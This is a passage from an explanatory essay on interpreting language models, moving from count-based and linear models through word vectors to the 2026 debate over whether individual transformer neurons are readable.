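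Still, inspecting an n-gram model can show what it doesn't use. Its formula has no place for a rule about verbs, so we can be sure the model doesn't use one. Barez and colleagues pointed out that behavioural tests can't establish this kind of absence, and nobody can establish it from a neural network's formula either.

### Exact explanations from linear weights

A linear classifier at least gives each word a single weight that applies wherever the word occurs. The classifier's score z is a constant plus the weight of each word in the text, and the logistic function turns z into the probability P of a yes. Rearranging that function gives ln(P / (1 − P)) = z, so the score is the logarithm of the odds, and each occurrence of a word adds its weight to that logarithm, whatever else the text contains. In the restaurant classifier, "food" has a weight of 2.0, so one occurrence multiplies the odds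 of a yes by e², or about 7.4. A list of the constant and the weights of the words in a message is a completely faithful explanation of the score, because the classifier computes the score by adding them up.

The explanation is exact for the odds, but the effect on the probability depends on the other words. "I want English" scores 0.1, which is a probability of 0.52. Adding "food", which has a weight of 2.0, raises the probability to 0.89. If a longer message already scored 4.0, adding "food" would raise the probability only from 0.982 to 0.998.

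Reading the largest weights can also expose a bad model quickly. *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification* (2020) describes a classifier trained on film reviews that gave large positive weights to words including "enjoyable", "masterpiece", "animated" and "spielberg". The first two express approval, while the last two apparently just happened to occur in favourable reviews. Anyone can spot "spielberg" in the list without running an experiment. But "spielberg" and "enjoyable" both simply have large positive weights, so a person has to decide which word is a good reason to call a review favourable.

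A classifier's word weights can reflect a confounder, a third variable related to both the words and the correct answer. For instance, if most of the favourable reviews in the training data came from one website, words typical of that site would get positive weights. Accuracy can fall rapidly when the confounder's influence changes between training and use. In *Robust Text Classification in the Presence of Confounding Bias*, Landeiro and Culotta estimated the effect of each word while holding the confounder constant, and in one setting accuracy rose from 60% to 81%. Their correction works only if someone has already identified and recorded the confounder, which can't be done from the weights alone.

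### Weights that the data do not determine

Suppose "San" and "Francisco" always occur together in a linear classifier's training texts, and the pair should add 2 to the score. The weights for "San" and "Francisco" could be 2 and 0, 1 and 1, or 5 and −3. All three versions give the same answer on every training text, but a reader would interpret each one differently. In the last version, "Francisco" seems to count against a yes.

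Designers usually add a penalty on large weights, called regularisation, which can break the tie. If the penalty is the sum of the squared weights, the penalties for the three versions are 4, 2 and 34, so training selects the even split. If it is the sum of their absolute values, the penalties are 2, 2 and 8, so the first two remain tied. Designers often choose absolute values because this sets many weights to zero, and people commonly regard the shorter list that remains as more interpretable. Here the list might include "San" and omit "Francisco" for no reason related to either word.

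The choice matters for new texts, because a message about San Diego would get 2, 1 or 5 points from "San", depending on the version. Few pairs of words in real text always occur together, but many are strongly correlated, and for these the data determine the sum of the two weights much better than each weight. A small change in the training texts can then move weight from one word to the other with hardly any effect on the predictions.

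A weight can also change sign when the designer adds another word to the model, even if the data determine every weight exactly. Consider four invented film reviews with ratings, in lower case so that "Great Britain" counts as an occurrence of "great":

| Review | Count of "great" | Count of "britain" | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| D | 3 | 1 | 2 |

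Every "britain" comes right after a "great", and the rating is the number of times the reviewer used "great" as praise. A linear model that only counts "britain" fits the ratings best with

rating = 0.5 + 1 × britain.

If it counts both words, the unique best fit is

rating = 1 × great − 1 × britain,

which is correct for all four reviews. The weight of "britain" has gone from +1 to −1. Neither number is a mistake. The reviews that mention Britain do have higher ratings on average, and subtracting "britain" is the right way to ignore a "great" that belongs to the name of a country.

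Statisticians call "britain" in the second model a suppressor variable, an input that improves the prediction by cancelling noise in another input. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) gives an example in which one input is the signal plus a disturbance, x₁ = s + d, and the other is the disturbance alone, x₂ = d. The model x₁ − x₂ recovers the signal exactly, with weights of 1 and −1. These weights are equal in size, so x₂ looks as important as x₁, although it contains none of the signal. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) describes a medical example in which a disease depends on blood pressure but not on age. Normal blood pressure rises with age, so a good model may still need age to correct for that rise.

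In 2014, Stefan Haufe and colleagues proposed replacing each weight with the covariance between that input and the model's output, which measures how the two vary together. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) analyses this remedy. If the signal and the disturbance are unrelated, the covariance between x₂ and the output is zero, as one would want. For the four reviews, the covariances are 0.75 for "great" and 0.25 for "britain". The weight of −1 for "britain" describes how the model uses the word, while the covariance is positive because the word tends to accompany higher ratings in these reviews. A reader who has only one of these numbers can easily mistake it for the other.

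*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) argues that such examples refute the common belief that linear models are easy to interpret, and cites Rudin among those who hold it. That conclusion seems too strong for small models. With two words, anyone who thinks about "Great Britain" can work out what the −1 is for, and Rudin's preferred models have only a few terms. But a text classifier may have 50,000 words, and the weight of each depends on how it correlates with all the others. The calculation is just as transparent, but explaining a particular weight could require looking at thousands of other words. Lipton had already warned in 2017 that checking linear weights against intuition may be specious.

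### Compressed counts before neural language models

The parameters discussed so far at least had labels. Many older models lost these labels when their tables were compressed, years before neural language models became common. We can use these compressed models to check whether opacity comes from neural networks or from compression.

Deerwester, Dumais and colleagues (1990), in *Indexing by Latent Semantic Analysis*, wanted to improve document search. People who look for the same thing use different words, so a search engine that only matches words misses relevant documents. They started with a table of how often each word occurs in each document, and applied singular value decomposition, a standard operation of linear algebra that rewrites a table X as a product of three others:

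X = T × S × D′.

T has a row of numbers for each word, D has a row for each document, and S has one number per factor, its singular value, which measures the factor's importance. Keeping only the k most important factors approximates the original table with the smallest squared error possible for k factors.

Their worked example has twelve words and the titles of nine technical memos, five about how people use computers and four about the branch of mathematics called graph theory. They keep two factors, with singular values of 3.34 and 2.54. The word "trees" gets the numbers 0.01 and 0.49, and the memo titled "Graph minors: A survey" gets 0.08 and 0.53. The approximate table therefore contains, for that word in that memo,

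0.01 × 3.34 × 0.08 + 0.49 × 2.54 × 0.53 = 0.66.

The original entry was 0 because the title doesn't contain "trees". The model filled it in because other graph theory titles contain the word. For the same reason, a search for "human computer interaction" finds all five memos on the subject, including two that share no indexed word with the query.

In this small example, one can more or less name the factors. The words "system" and "user" have large first numbers, and "graph", "trees" and "minors" have large second numbers. But Deerwester and colleagues chose the titles so that two factors would be enough. On a collection of medical abstracts, search precision (the share of retrieved documents that were relevant) rose from about 0.20 with 10 factors to about 0.50 with 100. They described the factors as artificial concepts and wrote that they "make no attempt to interpret the underlying factors",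 which they didn't need to do because a search only compares vectors.

Researchers could have chosen factors that people could interpret, as Harold Borko and Myrna Bernick did in 1963 when they applied a similar method to 260 abstracts and selected 21 factors. Their system sorted documents about as well as another automatic one. Deerwester and colleagues objected that it used only the few most significant words for each factor and discarded much of the information in the rest. So the conflict between interpretable factors and useful ones is considerably older than deep learning.

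Latent semantic analysis also has algorithmic transparency without decomposability, two of Lipton's notions that tend to go together in simpler models. The algorithm is highly transparent because its matrix decomposition has one solution in ordinary cases, apart from reversed signs. The model isn't decomposable, because nobody can say what the 57th number for "trees" stands for. Deerwester and colleagues also recognised that giving each word only one position is a limitation. The position of "bank" is a weighted average of its different meanings and may not correspond to any of them.

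Topic models compress the same kind of table into numbers that are easier to read. In latent Dirichlet allocation, which David Blei, Andrew Ng and Michael Jordan published in 2003, each topic is a list of probabilities for all the words, and each document is a mixture of topics:

P(word | document) = Σ P(topic | document) × P(word | topic), summing over topics.

Suppose a memo is 70% topic 1 and 30% topic 2, and "trees" has a probability of 0.001 in topic 1 and 0.05 in topic 2. Its probability in the memo is 0.7 × 0.001 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.0157. Because none of these numbers can be negative, one topic can't cancel part of another, unlike the factors in latent semantic analysis. A word can also have a high probability in more than one topic, as "bank" can in a topic about rivers and one about finance.

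Every parameter of a topic model therefore has a definition, although people have to name the topics. Experimenters have asked readers whether a topic's most probable words make sense together. Training is less predictable than a singular value decomposition, because the usual methods start from random values and can arrive at different topics for the same documents. Topic models are thus more decomposable than latent semantic analysis but less algorithmically transparent.

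### Word vectors as factorised counts

The program word2vec, which Tomas Mikolov and colleagues released in 2013, learns a vector for each word by a method borrowed from neural language models, but it has no stack of layers and no attention. In its skip-gram version, each word has one vector, w, for when it is the focus word and another, c, for when it is a nearby context word. For each pair of words that occur near each other, the program draws k random pairs. Training adjusts the vectors so that the logistic function of their dot product is close to 1 for the real pairs and close to 0 for the random ones. (The dot product multiplies two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results.)

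In 2014, Levy and Goldberg, in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, worked out what this procedure computes. Let a be the number of times a pair occurs in the data, and let N(w) and N(c) be the numbers of times its two words occur, out of N pairs in total. The program will then draw the same pair at random about b = k × N(w) × N(c) / N times. If x is the dot product of the two vectors and σ is the logistic function, training maximises

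a × ln σ(x) + b × ln σ(−x).

The maximum is where e^x = a / b, and therefore

x = ln[a × N / (N(w) × N(c))] − ln k.

The first term is the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of the two words, a measure of association that linguists had used since around 1990. It compares how often two words occur together with how often they would by chance. Suppose a text has a million pairs, "strong" is the word in 1,000 of them and "tea" is the context in 500. They would occur together 0.5 times by chance. If they occur together 20 times, the PMI is ln 40 = 3.69, and with k = 5 the best dot product is 3.69 − 1.61 = 2.08. So word2vec implicitly factorises a table of adjusted co-occurrence counts into two smaller tables, much as latent semantic analysis does with a table of words and documents. *On the Dimensionality of Word Embedding* (2018) describes a similar result for GloVe, another source of word vectors,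 which factorises a table of logarithms of counts.

The equation holds exactly only if the vectors are long enough for every dot product to take its best value independently. Real vectors have a few hundred entries for a vocabulary of many thousands of words, so training can only approximate these values, and it allows larger errors on rare pairs than on common ones. When Levy and Goldberg measured the effect on 1.5 billion words of Wikipedia, word2vec with 1,000 entries per vector came within 6% to 7.4% of the theoretical optimum.

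They then compared three ways of representing words. The first was the association table itself, with negative values replaced by zero. Each word had a row of 189,533 entries, each for a named context word. The second was a singular value decomposition of that table into 1,000 factors, and the third was word2vec with vectors of the same length. The similarity scores below are correlations with people's judgements of how similar two words are, and the analogy scores are shares of correct answers. Each score is for the method's best setting.

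| Representation | Similarity (WordSim353) | Similarity (MEN) | Mixed analogies | Syntactic analogies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Association table | 0.687 | 0.721 | 0.655 | 0.466 |
| Singular value decomposition | 0.691 | 0.735 | 0.567 | 0.448 |
| word2vec | 0.666 | 0.716 | 0.619 | 0.627 |

The three methods performed about equally well on similarity. Word2vec was clearly better only on syntactic analogies, such as "good is to best as smart is to smartest". Levy and Goldberg suspected that it did better there because it gives common pairs more influence.

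The comparison is good evidence that compression is enough to make a model opaque. All three methods learned from the same text. A person can look up "tea" in the association table, find the column for "strong" and understand the entry. The decomposition uses no neural network, but its 1,000 numbers for "tea" are no more readable than word2vec's.

Part of the reason, as with "San" and "Francisco", is that different parameters can give identical predictions. The vectors (3, 4) and (2, 0) have a dot product of 6. Turning both by 90 degrees gives (−4, 3) and (0, 2), whose dot product is also 6. Rotating all of word2vec's vectors together wouldn't change any of its predictions, so its training objective doesn't give the individual entries a meaning, and only distances and relative directions matter. A transformer is harder still to interpret because it computes new vectors for each text through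 many layers, but its embeddings would be hard to read even without those layers.

Compression does have a benefit for interpretation, which is that it can bring out patterns that no single count contains. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, studied the vectors that models such as word2vec learn for the names of the months. They found that how often two months occur together depends mainly on the time between them. From this they proved that the months should lie on a circle. Along the two strongest directions of variation, month number m has the coordinates

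(a × cos(30° × m), a × sin(30° × m)),

where the size a depends on how quickly co-occurrence falls off with time. Weaker directions repeat two, three or more times a year. Vectors trained on Wikipedia matched the prediction, and so did the internal representations of a large language model.

Other relations between words have similar explanations. In word vectors, "king" minus "man" plus "woman" is close to "queen". *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (2025) reports that this pattern is already present in the strongest components of a table of co-occurrence ratios. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) finds that words occur together less often the further apart they are in WordNet, a database that arranges concepts from general to specific. It uses this finding to explain how word2vec represents such hierarchies.

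To test whether the calendar comes from the 66 entries of the count table that pair one month with another, Karkada and colleagues deleted every sentence that mentioned two months and trained the vectors again. At moderate vector lengths, the circle was still there. Many other words vary with the time of year, as "snow" and "harvest" presumably do, and their co-occurrences with each month are enough to put the months in order. Someone could understand every entry in the original table and still miss this order, because it is spread over thousands of them.

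## Reading the neurons and learned features of neural language models

Rotating all of word2vec's vectors together doesn't change its predictions, so there is no reason to expect a single entry of a word vector to mean anything. A transformer's neurons are different because the model applies a nonlinear step, such as replacing negative values with zero, to each one separately. Rotating the neurons' inputs before that step would change what the model computes. Training could therefore give an individual neuron its own meaning, and researchers have looked for such meanings since at least 2012.

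Researchers usually run a large body of text through the model, record one neuron's activation at every token, and read the passages where it was highest. If the passages are all about ships, they label the neuron "ships". The results for language models were so discouraging that by 2023 much of the field had given up on single neurons. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers, including himself, had misread the evidence. Cammarata works at Goodfire, an interpretability startup.

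### Polysemantic neurons

In 2014, Google built an image classifier called InceptionV1. In 2020, Chris Olah and colleagues described one of its neurons, which responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. A neuron that responds to several seemingly unrelated things is called polysemantic.

Neurons in text models looked harder to interpret. In 2023 Cammarata started a project at OpenAI in which GPT-4 labeled all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, a language model from 2019. GPT-4 read passages marked with a neuron's activations and wrote a short explanation of what the neuron responded to. Using only that explanation, it then predicted the neuron's activation at each token of further passages, and the researchers correlated the predictions with the real activations. By the project's most generous measure, about 5,200 neurons (1.7%) were interpretable, meaning that the correlation was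 above 0.7 and the explanation accounted for about half of the variation in activation or more. A neuron could score low because it had no simple meaning, because GPT-4 missed the meaning, or because GPT-4 was bad at predicting activations from the explanation.

Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity*, from the same year, studied a much smaller model, a transformer with one layer and 512 neurons. A human rater scored each neuron from 0 to 14. The median score was 0, which meant the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about the neuron.

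### Superposition

The leading explanation was superposition, the hypothesis that networks store more features than they have neurons by having features share neurons. A feature is a property of the text that the model represents, often as a direction in its activations, which can involve many neurons. The Astral Codex Ten blog post *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* illustrates the idea with two neurons that represent five concepts.

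Suppose a model represents five concepts with two neurons, A and B. Each concept is a point on a circle, spaced 72 degrees apart, and the point's coordinates are the activations of A and B. "Dog" is at 0 degrees, or (1, 0), "apple" is at 72 degrees, or (0.31, 0.95), and "heart" is at 144 degrees, or (−0.81, 0.59). Neuron A has a nonzero activation for all five concepts, so a person who read the passages that affect it would find a mixture of concepts.

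A later layer can still identify which concept is present by taking the dot product of the activations with each of the five directions. If only "dog" is present, the result is 1 for "dog", 0.31 for its two neighbours and −0.81 for the other two. Subtracting 0.31 from each and replacing negative results with zero leaves only "dog", at 0.69.

The scheme fails when two concepts occur together. "Dog" and "heart" add up to (0.19, 0.59), and the dot products are 0.19 for "dog", 0.19 for "heart" and 0.62 for "apple". After the subtraction, only "apple" is left. But if each concept occurs independently in 1% of passages, two or more coincide in about one passage in a thousand, so the network can represent five concepts with two neurons and rarely make a mistake. Most properties of text are rare, which is why superposition seemed plausible for language models.

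The Alignment Forum post *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes the two concepts. If a network has more features than neurons (superposition), some neurons have to take part in more than one feature (polysemanticity). But neurons can also be polysemantic without superposition. For example, two neurons could represent just two features, in the directions (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). Both neurons would then be active for both features, although the network has enough neurons to give each feature its own.

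If superposition is common, reading neurons one at a time is close to hopeless. The network could have overlapped its features in many almost equally good ways, so we learn almost nothing about how the model works from seeing which features share a neuron.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

Researchers responded by trying to recover the features first and name them afterwards. A sparse autoencoder is a second network, trained to rewrite the activations of the first as a combination of a few features from a large learned list. Its training data are activation vectors x, collected from one place in the model over a very large number of tokens. For each vector, it first calculates a strength for every feature i on the list:

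f_i = max(0, w_i · x + b_i).

It then tries to rebuild x by adding up the features' directions d_i in proportion to their strengths, plus a constant vector c:

x̂ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_m d_m + c.

In the standard version, training adjusts all the w, b, d and c to minimise

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (f₁ + f₂ + … + f_m).

The first term is the squared error of the copy. The second penalises the use of many features, and the designer chooses λ to set how much accuracy to give up for a simpler description. The directions d_i must have a fixed length, because otherwise making them longer and the strengths smaller would reduce the penalty without changing the copy.

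We can work this out for the two neurons, with λ = 0.1 and c = 0. The activations for "apple" are (0.31, 0.95). If the list contains the "apple" direction, a strength of 1 copies them perfectly and the loss is 0.1. If it contains only the directions of the two neurons themselves, the strengths have to be 0.31 and 0.95, and the loss is 0.126. Training therefore favours the "apple" direction, although no one has supplied the concept. (The best strength is actually 0.95, with a loss of 0.0975, so this kind of autoencoder slightly underestimates its features.)

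The loss can also be lower for a wrong description. The activations for "dog" and "heart" together, (0.19, 0.59), lie exactly along the "apple" direction. The correct description needs two strengths of 1, which add 0.2 to the loss, while a strength of 0.62 for "apple" gives an equally good copy and adds 0.062. Such coincidences should be much rarer in a real layer with thousands of neurons, but the loss still doesn't measure meaning. In an update on the Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic's interpretability team publishes its work, researchers warned that a lower loss doesn't reliably mean more useful features, and that the relationship may break down in large models.

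After training, people or language models name each feature by reading the passages where it is strongest, as they did with neurons. In an early result, 4,096 features replaced the 512 neurons of Anthropic's one-layer model, and the median feature scored 12 out of 14 on the rubric, compared with 0 for the median neuron.

### Problems with learned features

Features turned out to be less specific than their labels. One feature in the one-layer model seemed to represent God. A later Astral Codex Ten post, *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, reports that when researchers looked more closely at such features, they found that the features could also activate on any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, or on text with no apparent connection. People had named the features after the passages that activated them most strongly, which were also the clearest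 examples.

According to the same post, different teams that mapped the same model got different features. Even one team can get different features when it repeats the training. In 2025, Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained autoencoders with about 131,000 features on the same data from Llama 3 8B, changing only the random starting values, and found that the autoencoders shared only about 30% of their features. Similarly, weights of 2 and 0 for "San" and "Francisco" fitted the training texts exactly as well as 1 and 1. If many lists of features reproduce the activations about equally well, a feature on one list may reflect the random starting values more than the model.

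In another experiment from 2025, Thomas Heap and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of transformers with random parameters, which had learned nothing from text. The resulting features were about as interpretable as those from trained transformers, as measured by an automated labelling system. A random network still turns each token into a particular vector, so an autoencoder can find a direction that corresponds to "tea", and a reader can label it by noticing that its passages all contain "tea". The network preserves this pattern from the text without having learned it. Features of trained models may still mean a great deal, but a readable label isn't enough to show that a model learned anything.

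Sparse autoencoders also did poorly on practical tasks. The benchmark AxBench tests how well methods can detect a concept in a model's activations or steer the model towards it. Simple baselines did better than sparse autoencoders, as Chris Potts, a linguist at Stanford University, recalls in *Methodological disaster zone*, his notes to a set of rap verses about interpretability. The first complaint in the verse on autoencoders is that training them is more art than science. By March 2025, Neel Nanda (2025), who leads the interpretability team at Google DeepMind, was discussing the waning enthusiasm for the method in an interview, *White-box Methods for AI Control*. That December, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) announced that the team had turned from ambitious reverse engineering to solving particular safety problems directly.

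### The return to neurons

Researchers had adopted sparse autoencoders because neurons seemed unreadable. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that a transformer's own neurons are as sparse as autoencoder features, so a description in terms of neurons need not be longer. This weakens one reason for preferring autoencoders. Neurons also don't depend on a second training run, so two teams studying the same model will always have the same neurons, even if they label them differently.

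Cammarata challenged superposition itself, starting with the cat and car neuron. When he looked again at the pictures that activated it and asked what they might have in common, he almost immediately saw a V shape. A Head Topics article, *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, adds that the neuron responds to the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, and that round shapes inhibit it. Cammarata revised the essay on October 30 to make clear that the neuron still detects cats and cars, with the V shape as the common element. The new description is better because it applies to new pictures, such as the pool table, that nobody would have expected from the label "cats and cars".

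He also trained versions of InceptionV1 with newer architectural improvements, keeping the size and training data the same. Almost none of the neurons in the original model's last layer were easy to interpret, compared with 99% to 100% in the improved model. He then varied the size of the network by a factor of 300. If superposition were the cause of polysemantic neurons, a small network should combine unrelated things because it has too few neurons to represent them separately. Instead, the neurons in smaller networks represented broader concepts. For example, a small network had one neuron for many kinds of car, while a larger one had a separate neuron for each kind. This is good evidence against superposition in that image model, but the result may not apply to language models because text has far more rare properties than a set of photographs.

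### Counting the poles of a language model

Cammarata's claim about language models is more tentative. From preliminary audits of Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, he and his colleagues estimate that about 90% of neuron poles have one main function, about 7% have two related ones, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood.

A pole is one of the two signs of a neuron's activation. In the original transformer, activations couldn't be negative, but many current models calculate them from two weighted sums of the same vector, a gate g and a second sum u:

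activation = g × σ(g) × u,

where σ is the logistic function. If g is 2 and u is 3, the activation is about 5.3, and if u is −3, it is about −5.3. If g is −4, the gate is nearly closed and the activation is only −0.2 for u = 3. The layer adds the neuron's fixed direction to the running vector in proportion to this activation, so the same neuron can push the vector either way. Positive and negative activations can occur in quite different texts, which is why Goodfire counts them separately. Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million neurons and therefore 3.3 million poles, of which 2% to 4% would be between 65,000 and 130,000.

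Cammarata thinks most of the remaining appearance of polysemanticity comes from what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron branches out during training from its original use into related ones. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last uses would call the neuron polysemantic. In another example from the essay, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *I Can See Everything*, a neuron in a frontier model responded to "pr", to encoded web addresses and to some Bengali. When Cammarata decoded the addresses, he found "pr" words, and translating the Bengali also led back to "pr".

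Each of these explanations is convincing on its own, but finding them depends heavily on the observer's patience. Cammarata himself writes that polysemanticity is often a claim about the observer, since it means that no one has found a good explanation yet. By that standard, no number of odd examples can establish that a neuron really is polysemantic. The history of the "iy" neuron also explains why its uses are connected, but not which of them accounts for a particular activation.

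The 90% figure also depends on how many weak activations one counts and what one accepts as a single thing, according to Cammarata, who warns against treating it as precise. For example, a neuron for the *Titanic* responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Its apparently unrelated activations often came just before the word "boat", a pattern his team's tool had missed because it looked only at the preceding text. When he examined smaller samples more closely and counted only strong activations, about 97% of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures.

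thezvi points out that the 1.7% and 90% figures for readable neurons, reported three years apart, aren't comparable. They come from different models, and the 2023 figure of 1.7% counts neurons whose explanations predicted their activations to a set level of accuracy, while the 90% figure estimates how many poles have one main job. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* offers a fairer comparison. Cammarata returned to GPT-2 XL, the model behind the 1.7% figure, with modern AI tools and estimated that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons have one main meaning. Because the model is the same, better tools and a different standard must account for the whole increase, although it is unclear how much each contributed.

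### Tests of whether descriptions predict activations

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), published in November, presents the technical results that Cammarata, one of its five authors, had promised. It studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of the model has many separate groups of neurons, called experts, and a small program called the router selects a few of them for each token. One further expert, the shared expert, is always on.

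They first tested how many neurons the model needs at a time. For each token, they kept the 320 strongest of the 4,096 neurons in the selected experts and set the other 92.2% to zero. This raised the model's prediction loss by 2.9%. For example, a 2.9% rise from a loss of 2.0 would take perplexity from 7.4 to 7.8. So a person who wants to explain a prediction can ignore most of the expert neurons without losing much, but this doesn't show that the remaining neurons are understandable.

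The result also depends on what one counts. A researcher or group posting under the name inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, noticed that Tigges and colleagues had left the shared expert untouched. With its neurons included, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under the original rule. If all the neurons compete on equal terms, 12% are enough to stay within the same 2.9% rise. inneratom-ai then applied this limit to 23 open models. In each family of ordinary models, without experts, the larger ones needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number:

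| Family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

In Gemma 3 the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the total number of neurons grew 36-fold. For someone trying to follow a prediction, the number matters more than the share. A bigram model needs only one division to make a prediction. Even if all 286,000 neurons had perfect labels, reading them at one per second without a break would take more than three days for a single token.

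inneratom-ai also found that in two mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the router. The neurons in an expert seem to respond to few kinds of token partly because the router sends them few kinds of token. The same may not be true of the model Tigges and colleagues used, where the choice of expert depends much less on which token it is.

Tigges and colleagues next traced which earlier parts of the model drive a neuron and which later parts use its output, then grouped activations with similar patterns into "modes". Most neurons had a single mode, or one mode that accounted for nearly all of their effect. One neuron for Colorado, for example, has a rare second mode for tornadoes. The researchers concede that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, but claim that a neuron's important activations have a few functions that a short description can cover.

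AI agents experimented on neurons and wrote a description of each. To test each description, a separate model used it to predict whether the neuron would activate in a given passage. The model was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.

Random text is an easy comparison. Hardly any random passages mention ships at all, so for a neuron that responds to the *Titanic*, the label "ships" would do about as well as the label "*Titanic*". Passages about other shipwrecks would be a harder test. In ordinary use, a prediction of activity would also be right much less than 95% of the time if the neuron rarely activates. Suppose a neuron activates strongly in one passage out of 1,000, and the judge correctly classifies 95% of the passages where it does and 95% of those where it doesn't. Among 100,000 passages, the judge would correctly pick out 95 of the 100 where the neuron activates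 and wrongly pick out 4,995 others, so fewer than 2% of its picks would be right.

Their simulation test is more demanding. Silencing a neuron makes the model's predictions worse. They had a model use the neuron's description to estimate its activation on each token, then replaced the real values with the estimates. Where the neuron was strongly active, this reversed 73% of the damage that could be reversed. The test measures how much of the neuron's effect the description captures, so a vague label that fits every passage shouldn't do well.

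The agents could also write new text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens, so their descriptions don't merely summarise the passages they had read. A neuron might still respond to something else as well, since finding one reliable way to activate it doesn't show whether there are others.

Both the sparsity and the simulation results concern strong activations. Tigges and colleagues found that neurons have most of their effect through the highest 3% and the lowest 3% of their activations. Conveniently, these are also the activations that the researchers can describe most precisely. The 2023 project had set a harder test for explanations, because even its most generous measure also included activations in randomly chosen text.

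### Reading what a neuron adds

Much of the disagreement about polysemantic neurons comes from looking only at what activates them. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, research from Anthropic's fellowship programme, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what each neuron adds to the running vector. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B activates in two unrelated questions, one about a password-cracking program and one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The program is called John the Ripper, and in both cases the neuron makes "John" more likely as the next token. An automated description of the neuron, based on the texts that activate it, doesn't mention John.

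Shone and Dunlap estimate that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. A neuron could still add different concepts on different occasions, so this doesn't mean that 99% of neurons have one meaning. They also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers, which makes neurons from different parts of the model easier to compare. Facts are spread over many neurons, and making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many of them. But the neurons involved mostly represent concepts related to the fact, so a person can still interpret them.

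In this respect, a neuron is easier to interpret than an entry in a word vector but somewhat harder than a row in a table of counts. It is harder than the row because its label is a hypothesis that researchers have to test against the texts that activate the neuron and against the neuron's output, whereas the label on the row for "want" is correct by construction.

### From labeled neurons to an understood model

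In the two-neuron network that detected complaints, one neuron counts how many of the words "not" and "bad" are present, and the other is active only if both are. These descriptions are complete, but a reader also needs to know how the network combines the two neurons to tell that "not bad" isn't a complaint. In a network this small, a reader can find that out in a few seconds. But Qwen3-32B has more than a trillion pairs of neurons, and a neuron's effect can depend on many others at once.

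Nanda's main objection is of this kind. He doubts that researchers who have explained part of what a neuron does can ever be sure they have explained all of it, Hindustan Times reports. For example, a neuron for pointed objects might contribute to a plan for world domination whenever a neuron for socks is also active. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, he also thinks Cammarata defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely, and several of the essay's examples still look polysemantic to him. He called the work interesting but not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability.

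Potts and Jacob Hilton, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center, were harsher in comments made to MIT Technology Review or online and summarised in *Media Monitor* (2026). Potts called the essay little more than a hunch and said it doesn't make the underlying problems easier. Hilton wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture of the field. Both responded in October, before Tigges and colleagues published their tests. Those tests make "hunch" too dismissive for the claim about individual neurons, but they don't answer Potts's objection that the underlying problems are no easier.

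Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% could both be right. Cammarata counts poles with a recognisable main function. Each neuron in Qwen3-32B has 15,360 parameters, and a label such as "ships" describes roughly when those parameters produce a strong activation but explains little about how they do so. Someone who counts a part as understood only when its parameters explain its exact output could accept all of Cammarata's labels and still say that almost nothing is understood. In Lipton's terms, neuron labels help with the decomposability of a model's intermediate results much more than with that of its parameters.

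Cammarata agrees that some readers have taken his claims too far and that it's an open question how much combinations of neurons matter, but he is optimistic that understanding will build on itself. He compares a network to a jigsaw or a crossword, where each part solved limits what the others can be, and says that larger models have narrower neurons that are easier to recognise. If this is right, understanding a whole model could be easier than searching it for a broad concept such as deception, which probably consists of many smaller parts, though he calls this idea highly speculative. Narrower neurons make each label easier to find, but inneratom-ai's measurements suggest that larger models also combine more neurons for each token.

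Goodfire has a commercial interest in the answer. Investors valued it at $1.25 billion in February 2026, and it publishes product demos and partnership announcements alongside its research. It had earlier promoted the competing method, using sparse autoencoders in *Understanding and Steering Llama 3*. The case for reading neurons doesn't depend on Goodfire alone, since Arora and colleagues, and Shone and Dunlap, reached similar conclusions outside the company. So far, though, the 90% estimate depends only on Goodfire's work, and inneratom-ai has announced a labelling study to test it.

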